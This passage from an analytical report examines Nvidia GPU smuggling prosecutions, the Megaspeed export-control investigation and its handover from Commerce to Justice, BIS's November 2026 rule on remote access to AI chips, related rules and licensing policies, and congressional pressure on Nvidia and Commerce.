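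The California, Florida and Super Micro cases have nine defendants in total. The other eight would have to come from the December ring and from two investigations that the departments haven't identified. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the statement.

The Florida case shows how simple such a scheme can be. The men bought chips through a front company called Janford Realtor, which never did a real estate deal, as Gerut (2025) reported in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. One defendant, Brian Raymond, owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's GPUs and allegedly supplied some of the chips himself. A real estate agency ordering data center hardware is an obvious red flag, but it won't stop a sale if the seller is part of the scheme. Each man faces up to 20 years in prison for evading export controls, 10 for smuggling, and 20 for each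 count of money laundering.

The Super Micro case is much larger. US prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to export servers to China: the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan, and a broker who used to work there. They allegedly disguised the servers as sales to Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. Liaw left the board after the indictment. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself.

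Taiwanese prosecutors have opened their own investigation into a similar scheme. They searched Super Micro's offices in Taiwan in June, and on July 24 they searched the home and workplace of an Nvidia employee surnamed Chang, whom they detained. Nvidia called smuggling a "nonstarter" because diverted products get no service or updates. In August, according to Modern Action's *Nvidia employee charged with smuggling advanced chips into China* (2026), prosecutors charged a Taiwan-based Nvidia manager, who is presumably the same man. Selling restricted chips to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan at the time, so prosecutors have relied on laws against false paperwork. The US case against Liaw and the other two was still open at the end of July, and its progress since then is unclear.

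Whether the "billions" in the joint statement is accurate depends on how one counts the Super Micro case. Baptista reported in March that the charges covered at least $2.5 billion of technology. In a June 1 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren put the diverted servers at about $510 million, citing the Justice Department's announcement. The larger figure is probably the value of everything sold through the scheme, and the smaller one the value of what prosecutors can show reached China. The departments' claim is fair if the larger figure is used, and Super Micro then makes up more than nine-tenths of the known total. If the smaller figure is used, the four known cases total less than $1 billion.

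The extent of the December ring's exports is similarly uncertain. A letter from Rep. Amo's office describes $160 million in completed exports, while Warren's describes "exports and attempted exports". The difference matters for an enforcement agency because attempted exports may include chips that agents stopped.

Even if all the figures are right, 17 is the number of defendants charged, and prosecutors still have to win most of the cases. The count also gives little indication of whether officials held back other investigations. On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported insiders' claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had done so. One source told the broadcaster that "cases died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. A list of successful referrals can't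 refute this, because the cases in question would never have reached a prosecutor. Anonymous complaints don't prove it either, since agents may make the same complaint after losing an argument about a weak case.

### The eighteenfold increase in penalties

The departments also say that Commerce has raised monetary penalties in export control cases to new highs, "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". They don't give a baseline or a period. The figure seems unlikely to compare the two administrations' totals. In April 2023, under Biden, BIS announced a $300 million penalty against Seagate for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. Eighteen times that penalty alone is $5.4 billion, a sum the departments would presumably have mentioned. They may have compared yearly averages or typical fines, but the public can't tell.

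The figure covers all export control cases, so it isn't evidence about chips in particular. A few large settlements can also multiply the total without making smuggling harder. Lutnick has talked about fines partly as income. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) quotes him telling a congressional committee in April that BIS agents stop companies and "then we fine these companies and make way, way more revenue". Fining an established company that broke the rules is worthwhile, but it will not deter people like the owners of Janford Realtor, who can abandon a front company and set up another.

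At that hearing Lutnick asked for nearly $152 million for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement unit was overburdened, according to Legis1. His description makes it more likely that BIS did not pursue some leads for lack of staff, whatever his superiors wanted, though a small, overworked unit can still win good cases.

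### The Megaspeed investigation up to June 2025

Commerce opened the case in 2024 after what the departments call "proactive monitoring" revealed suspicious activity. Late that year it ran post-shipment checks on Megaspeed, comparing where the hardware had gone with the destination and customer listed in the sales paperwork. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that US authorities also asked for records about Megaspeed around that time, but he did not identify which authority, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

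Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. Evertiq reported that the country's police and customs suspected Megaspeed and several other companies of making false declarations when they bought servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere.

In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales mattered because Megaspeed could also get Nvidia's chips from server makers, as its dealings with Aivres show. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, a date that Teter has since disputed.

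On June 24 BIS carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, they should be. The US departments say their agents made the check with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that BIS made the check in her presence and that Singapore's police interviewed her separately, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). If only Singapore's police questioned her, US prosecutors may need Singapore's help to use her answers.

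The departments do not say what the agents found. They call the visit an "enforcement action", though it consisted of an inspection and an interview. Justice went on to lead a criminal investigation, which suggests that the visit did not clear Megaspeed, but there is no public inventory of what was in the building.

Cooperation with Singapore seems to have weakened afterwards. Its government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of any offense by Alice Huang. But they thought she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, so they issued her a warning and barred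 her from returning.

The police may still have found diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions. Its police therefore needed a breach of local law, such as a false customs declaration, and someone could send an Nvidia server on to China in violation of US rules without breaking Singapore's. The two governments said in November that they would keep discussing the case, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

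### How the case moved to Justice

In 2025 Teter telephoned Kessler, and in August he emailed the BIS agents on the case, telling them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Later that year Commerce stopped its work and Justice took over.

The New York Times published this account on November 9, and Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces a long extract. A week later the departments gave their own version:

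| | New York Times, in the extract on Slashdot | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | Current and former officials and others, unnamed | Both departments, officially |
| Event before the handover | Teter's emails to the agents, August 2025 | End-use check and interview, June 2025 |
| Date of the handover | Late 2025 | After the June check, no date |
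| Reason | To avoid compromising the investigation | None |
| Nvidia's contact with officials | Central to the story | No mention |

The two versions can both be true, because a transfer in late 2025 came after both the June check and the August emails. The departments say they want to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but they don't specify which reports or deny that Teter wrote to the agents. So the statement establishes that Justice is leading a criminal investigation, but not why it took the lead.

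The Times report shows less than its headline might suggest. Its sources say that officials moved the case quickly to protect it, because some of them thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the investigation. By their account, Nvidia's intervention did cause the halt, but the investigation continued at a department that can bring criminal charges, so Teter's involvement made Megaspeed's position worse.

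The pause could also have an ordinary explanation. BIS can fine companies and restrict their trade, but only the Justice Department can prosecute. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to pause so that two sets of investigators don't question the same witnesses or disclose evidence too early. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Commerce paused at Justice's request, which would fit either explanation. Only the request itself, or someone who helped write it, could show which reason mattered more.

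### What Kessler and Teter were doing

Kessler has not answered reporters' questions. A Commerce official told the Times that he replied to the agents' forwarded emails by telling them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. He replied within hours, according to Public Trust Tracker. A Commerce official also said that Kessler did not direct the agents to share information with Nvidia. If this account is accurate, his reply was proper. But it doesn't settle whether he had given Teter permission to contact the agents, as Teter claimed, or what the two men had discussed on the phone.

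YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) summarizes reports that investigators received two further orders. The first, given weeks after Teter's call, was to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The second was not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The department has not said who gave the first order or on what authority. Agencies commonly use a single point of contact to stop a company from playing officials off against each other. Kessler, however, was a political appointee who had already spoken to Nvidia's lawyer, and an agent who wanted more sales records from the company would have had to ask him first. YAC News points out that the sequence of events doesn't show that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision in the case.

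Nvidia says Teter wanted to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal transshipment. A spokesman added that the company had consulted officials to answer their questions. The Times describes the emails as an attempt to get information about the inquiry. A lawyer could easily want both. The emails would show what he asked for.

Teter's December 2 testimony makes his motives look less simple. He first learned of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, when a senior Nvidia executive told him about a meeting on Singapore's investigation of her. Jensen Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed had attended that meeting. Teter understood that senior executives wanted him to find out what was going on, and then began talking to Megaspeed and BIS, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

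House investigators asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority chose that quotation for a press release, and considering a possibility does not mean believing it. Still, if Teter had felt sure that his chief executive had acted for ordinary business reasons, he would probably have said so.

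### June or October

The joint statement may itself be wrong about the June date. Teter testified that he ordered the block on Megaspeed in October 2025, after the refused inspection in Malaysia. "I'm only sure that we did it in October," he said. He also said that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". His wording allows for an earlier restriction that he did not remember. But he spoke under oath before the chairmen and senior Democrats of two committees, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), and he described what led him to order the block.

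If Nvidia cut off Megaspeed in October 2025 rather than June, its record looks worse. The company would have acted about 13 months before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, instead of 17, and about five months after investigators asked for its sales records. It would also still have been willing to sell to Megaspeed when Teter wrote to the agents about it in August. On the other hand, Nvidia's denial in October that Megaspeed had ties to China would no longer have come four months after the block.

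A wrong date would embarrass the departments mainly because they issued the statement to correct other people's mistakes. Their account of their own actions doesn't depend on the date.

### Why the listing took until November 2026

The dispute about the handover has drawn attention away from how long BIS took to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. BIS can list a company without charging it or proving a crime. It inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not list it until November 23, 2026. In the meantime, server makers could keep supplying the company, and it continued to import Nvidia chips.

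Bessent said on November 13 that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favored listing Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said. Democratic senators have also accused Commerce of delay, but Bessent's criticism carries more weight because he sits in the same cabinet as Lutnick. He may also have wanted to deflect blame from his own department.

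The departments did not answer this in their statement. They could argue that a listing might have disrupted the criminal investigation, which would be a good reason to wait early in a secret inquiry. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 24, 2025, when agents visited its premises. BIS also eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open and nobody had been charged. So the investigation cannot have ruled out a listing altogether, though prosecutors may have asked for time. Without a record of such a request, Bessent's account is stronger.

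### President Trump's comments

Trump has defended Jensen Huang more firmly than he has defended his own Commerce Department. On November 9, the day the Times article appeared, he said of Huang, "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong." He also said that day that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang, which neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed. On November 16, when the departments were crediting Lutnick's leadership for the Megaspeed investigation, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." The remark is vague, but it is closer to Bessent's complaint than to the departments' joint statement.

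Accounts also differ on what Trump knew. Reporters asked him on November 9 whether he had known about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent when Huang joined his trip to China in May 2026. "No, I didn't hear about it then," he replied. The Times reported that officials had briefed him on it in October 2025, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised it with him during a refueling stop in Alaska on the way to China. Both claims rest on unnamed sources, though CNN also reported the Alaska conversation, citing one source of its own. If the October briefing took place, Trump knew about the relationship before his administration began to allow exports of the H200 in January 2026. That wouldn't show that he interfered in the Megaspeed case, and neither outlet alleged in these reports that he did.

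Trump's comments could still affect the case because he can dismiss the attorney general, Todd Blanche. Blanche's department is investigating a former customer of a company whose chief executive Trump has publicly defended. In early December, Blanche denied that the department was investigating Lutnick over Nvidia's exports, according to EconoTimes. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

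### No charges yet

As of December 7, 2026, neither the United States nor Singapore had brought charges over Megaspeed. The joint statement announced no indictment and gave no number or value for the chips involved, as 黃 (2026) noted in the Taiwanese report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. The departments promise to fully prosecute any crimes by Megaspeed but have not publicly said that a crime took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025. It has hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, which could resolve much of the uncertainty if the company lets BIS check the results. Nvidia can't supply a full inventory, since Teter testified that its staff had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion.

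There is no sign that *Covert Compute* led to any US enforcement after September 9. The four known smuggling prosecutions all began before that date, and none appears from public descriptions to concern the resellers in C4ADS's university contracts. The grand jury subpoena that the server maker 2CRSi disclosed in October concerned a client the company itself had reported. In their joint statement, the departments say they broke their usual silence because Megaspeed had "attracted significant public attention in the last week", the week after Jensen Huang's affair became public.

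## New export rules on remote access and Chinese-owned companies

While the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, BIS changed the rules for companies like it. Since November 19, 2026, data centers outside the United States have needed a US license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. But BIS has kept its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies suspended until January 2027, and since January 2026 it has been willing to license sales of H200 chips to China itself. The new controls would greatly affect a company like Megaspeed, but they have little effect on the resellers that supply Chinese universities.

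### What the remote-access rule requires

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, TechSpot reported in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In such rentals, the chips stay in the data center and only the results are sent to the customer. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

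US officials were working on a remote access rule before C4ADS published *Covert Compute*. In late August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that industry might see the rule as soon as September. Around November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department push back on criticism.

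The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included an unusual disclaimer in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written the rule. (Under an executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence" for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce over Megaspeed days earlier, so the disclaimer may reflect that quarrel.

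The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export an advanced chip, re-export it, or transfer it within a foreign country if the party doing so has "knowledge" that the chip will be used in a data center that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" presumably has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in export law, where awareness of a high probability is enough. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mistakenly described the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. The rule covers data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer has its headquarters or ultimate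 parent.

The control covers advanced processors, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory as a separate item, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unlike some other export controls, it has no exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, so it covers a server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips.

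"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is about 330 chips for Nvidia's newer B200, which is more than twice as fast.

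The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese customer renting 700 H100s at each of three unconnected sites would apparently stay below it. Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but would still work for running finished models.

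BIS makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products or videos to show people, reasoning that these "do not pose the same national security threat". But the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, so an inspector would have to know what the customer is computing. The exception could also help the customers at issue, because Alibaba and ByteDance, which the New York Times identified as cloud customers of Megaspeed and Aolani, run large shopping and video services.

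The rule also seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad.

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a license to physically obtain the same chips. It argues that remote computing power could help a foreign military or intelligence service develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. If those are the dangers, it matters little whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor, and the old rule was hard to defend. The threshold is harder to assess, because 700 H100s provide a lot of computing power for a weapons laboratory but very little for a company training a leading AI model.

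### An example: a data center in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and now rents 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. At about 15,800 TPP each, the rented chips total about 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold. The rental needed no license before November 19.

If the contract was already running on that date, the Malaysian company has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the company may well get one. If it doesn't apply, the stated consequence would affect its future purchases. That threat is weak if the company plans to run its H100s until they wear out, though it would be serious if the company wants newer chips every year or two.

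If the contract starts later, the company needs a license before it begins, even though no hardware moves, because the rule treats the new use of the chips as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company took part in the original export.

Changing the facts changes the answer:

- If the developer rents 700 chips instead of 1,000, the total is 11.1 million TPP and the rental needs no license.
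- If the developer signs through a subsidiary in Singapore, the license requirement still applies, because the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.
- If the developer moves its headquarters and its parent company to Singapore, it may fall outside the rule. BIS expects data centers to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but the license requirement itself depends on headquarters.
- If the Malaysian company orders 500 more chips for the same customer, its supplier needs a license both because of the customer and because the chips are going to Malaysia.

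### Licenses for five more countries

Another part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centers in Johor without a license, unless it rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

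The licensing requirement may do more against smuggling than the control on rentals, though it won't stop anyone who mislabels a shipment. Previously, an exporter shipping servers to Malaysia had to judge the buyer for itself, and BIS might hear about the sale only afterwards. Now BIS can see the buyer's name and the quantity beforehand, and it can refuse. Under this requirement, the defendants in the Super Micro case would have had to convince a licensing officer of their alleged cover story.

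BIS also warns governments that tolerate evasion that they may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. Singapore has the most obvious reason to worry, because it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions.

The same document also loosens some controls by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so little changes in practice, but the rescission also removes a control on exporting the trained weights of AI models.

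### The American subsidiary of a blacklisted company

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. Some confusion arose after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* both read the guidance as confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied. So if Megaspeed's ultimate parent had turned out to be a company in China, its suppliers would have needed licenses all along. An ultimate parent is difficult to identify when the owners are hidden behind a shell company in a third country.

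But the 2023 requirement applies to exports to Chinese-owned companies, so it doesn't stop a Chinese-owned company in the United States from buying chips there and exporting them to somebody else. Shortly before C4ADS published its report, news outlets described how this worked for Aivres, the American arm of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.

When Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California, nothing leaves the country, so no export license is needed. When Aivres then ships servers to a data center company in Malaysia, whether it needs a license depends on the destination and the recipient. Until November, shipments to Malaysia did not require one based on the destination, and a recipient such as Aolani was neither on the Entity List nor openly Chinese. Inspur's own listing did not block these shipments, because the Entity List restricts what others may send to a listed organization.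 Aivres could therefore export billions of dollars' worth of servers to Southeast Asia without breaking these rules, provided it didn't know that they would later be used illegally.

The November rule closes much of this gap without mentioning subsidiaries. Aivres now needs a license to ship to a Malaysian company, because the exemption for American companies depends on who receives the chips. The gap remains for shipments to countries where the rules don't require a license. BIS could close it completely by restricting sales to Aivres inside the United States, but export controls are poorly suited to domestic sales.

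### The suspended rule on affiliates

In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule that seems to fit Aivres closely, usually called the affiliates rule or the 50% rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts '50% Rule'* (2025) explains that the rule automatically extends the Entity List to any company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organizations. If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, the firm counts as listed too. Previously, BIS treated a subsidiary as legally distinct from its parent and had to list it by name.

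However, the rule would probably not have applied to Aivres. Steptoe's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through a New 50 Percent Rule* describes the rule as restricting foreign entities, and Aivres is American. Accounts also differ on whether Inspur still owns it. Even if Aivres were listed, the restrictions would cover exports it received, whereas its business is buying chips in the United States and sending them abroad.

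The rule has been in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on November 10, 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it to January 10, 2027.

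Trade diplomacy is again the likely reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the US-China truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on the day the old suspension was to expire, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations, also for two months, citing the latest round of trade talks.

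BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List two weeks after extending the suspension of the affiliates rule. If the rule had been in force, it would have automatically covered every foreign subsidiary in which Megaspeed held at least a 50% stake. Without it, BIS has to find and name each subsidiary, and Megaspeed could in principle set up another.

### Legal sales of the H200

In January 2026, the US government made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some advanced chips directly. BIS had presumed that it would deny licenses to export these chips to China. Since January 15, it has decided case by case for certain commercially available chips, including the H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The change does not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

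Under the conditions BIS published in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter has to show that sales to China will not leave American customers short of chips or take up factory capacity that would serve them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer has to screen its remote users, and existing bans on military and blacklisted users still apply. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm what the chips can do. The applicant has to list its remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

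The cap and the laboratory tests limit how many chips China gets and how powerful they are, but not where a chip goes after the sale. That depends on the end-user bans and the buyer's own screening, and BIS can inspect a buyer in China much less easily than one in Singapore. If American customers took 100,000 H200s, as many as 50,000 could go to China, nearly 900 times the 56 chips that C4ADS counted in university contracts.

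The January policy and the November rule treat the H200 similarly. A Chinese company now needs government approval whether it buys an H200 for use in China or rents a thousand of them in Malaysia, and BIS decides both kinds of application case by case. Oddly, a Chinese company has little hope of a license to buy one Blackwell chip, but BIS would review its application to rent several hundred abroad case by case. The strictness of the November rule will depend heavily on how many of those rental licenses BIS grants.

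### Which of C4ADS's three routes the rules reach

C4ADS described purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through third countries, and a Singapore company with obscure owners. The rules affect them very differently:

| Rule | University purchases | Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control on remote access | No | No | Yes, for large rentals to Chinese companies |
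| License for five countries | Only if the chips passed through one of them | Malaysia yes, Vietnam probably under an older requirement, India apparently not | Yes, for imports to Singapore and Malaysia |
| Affiliates rule (suspended) | Only buyers that listed organizations own | Only recipients that listed organizations own | Would cover its foreign subsidiaries |
| January policy on the H200 | Creates a legal supply inside China | Gives some buyers a legal alternative | Little effect |

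The remote-access control does not cover the universities, both because they have the chips on site and because they buy so few. Even if all 56 chips that C4ADS counted were H100s, they would total less than 0.9 million TPP, about 7% of the threshold. Megaspeed, by contrast, has bought more than 136,000 GPUs since 2023. If they were all H100s, renting out about 0.6% of them to Chinese companies would be enough to require a license.

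Vietnam is not one of the five countries, but exports there probably need a license too. Morrison Foerster says the rule restores an earlier license requirement for a group of countries, and Vietnam has long belonged to that group. Exports to India appear not to need a license, and smugglers who used Malaysia could move there.

The January policy may even make it easier for the universities to get restricted chips, because a blacklisted buyer no longer needs a smuggler if a licensed company in the same city will resell it an H200.

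### Objections to the remote-access rule

China's Commerce Ministry objected the day after the rule's release. On November 17 it warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule took effect two days later.

As of early December, no chipmaker, cloud company or Chinese customer was known to have objected publicly under its own name. Nvidia has said it is applying the rule. CyberScoop reported that BIS used its powers under a 2018 law to issue the rule without advance notice and comment, so companies had no formal opportunity to object beforehand. They can submit comments until January 19, 2027. BIS is not yet known to have answered any criticism, which agencies usually do when they revise a rule.

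Morrison Foerster has already suggested points its clients might complain about, including the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. An operator with several sites may have to separate the computing power it sells to Chinese companies from the rest, or risk having it all counted together.

The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments "contestable". This could become the most serious dispute. For 17 years, data centers could cite a BIS opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. If BIS now treats some of those rentals as violations, operators who relied on that opinion have a strong complaint. Their complaint about needing a license in future is much weaker, since a government may change what it controls.

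## What members of Congress demanded and proposed

BIS can rewrite or suspend its own rules, as it did with the affiliates rule, but it has no such power over laws. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defense bill. The bills would ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China for at least 18 months, make exporters verify where chips end up, and restrict the equipment that China needs to make its own. All three were in the Senate's draft two months before C4ADS published *Covert Compute*. Members of both parties had also questioned Nvidia and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed.

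### Two letters from before the report

Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick about Megaspeed on October 13, 2025, four days after the New York Times published its investigation of the company. In the letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2025), he called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. He also described a Malaysian data center where US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes. The boxed chips are a reasonable cause for suspicion, because a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from chips it hasn't installed.

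Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and any ties it had to American chip companies. Commerce had already opened an investigation the year before and inspected Megaspeed in June, but nothing in Cotton's letter suggests that he knew. His question about ties to chip companies seems more justified now, because the public learned of Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive 13 months after the letter.

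The second letter followed the Super Micro indictment. On March 23, 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Lutnick for three things, according to the text published by the Senate Banking Committee:

- Pause and review every active license for Nvidia's advanced chips bound for China or for middlemen in Southeast Asia, until BIS had verified the end users in person.
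- Require future buyers in Southeast Asia to accept commitments that outsiders can audit, and revoke the license automatically after a verified breach.
- Determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made false statements about diversion, and whether those statements had influenced licensing.

The senators argued that if Nvidia couldn't stop customers in Southeast Asia from sending chips to China, it was "extremely implausible" that it could control what happened to chips shipped to China directly. This is a strong argument against H200 licenses. But a pause on licenses would have done much less in Southeast Asia, because until BIS changed the rules in November, exporters needed a license to ship to Malaysia or Singapore only if the buyer itself was restricted.

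The Commerce Department defended its policy, replying that selling H200s to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Nvidia said strict compliance was a top priority and called existing enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". Neither reply addressed the senators' point about Southeast Asia.

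Neither letter cites C4ADS. Cotton's footnotes cite news articles and a post by President Trump, and Banks and Warren relied on news reports and the export regulations. Both letters predate *Covert Compute*, though C4ADS's work on Chinese procurement had appeared in the New York Times in 2024. There is also no known citation of the group in congressional letters or hearings since September 2026. Members may have mentioned it in passing, particularly when House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for roughly 12 hours.

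### New pressure in the fall of 2026

Two weeks after C4ADS published its report, Democratic senators held a news conference about chips in response to President Trump's summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, rather than to the report. Chuck Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim were pressing Trump over how he dealt with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren also wanted Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang would not be at the negotiating table, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* on the trade site Auton AI News.

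Republican leaders became much more active in November, after Huang's affair became public. By November 13, the Senate Banking Committee had asked Huang and Lutnick to testify in December or face subpoenas, citing "grave national security concerns", according to Pringle's *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* (2026). The committee, which had a Republican majority, oversees export controls.

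Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department in a letter to Lutnick of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies, EconoTimes reported. She argued that the delay let Chinese companies keep using overseas data centers, and that the delay and this remote access together put the American lead in technology at risk. BIS issued its remote-access rule within days of the letter, but officials had been drafting it since at least August.

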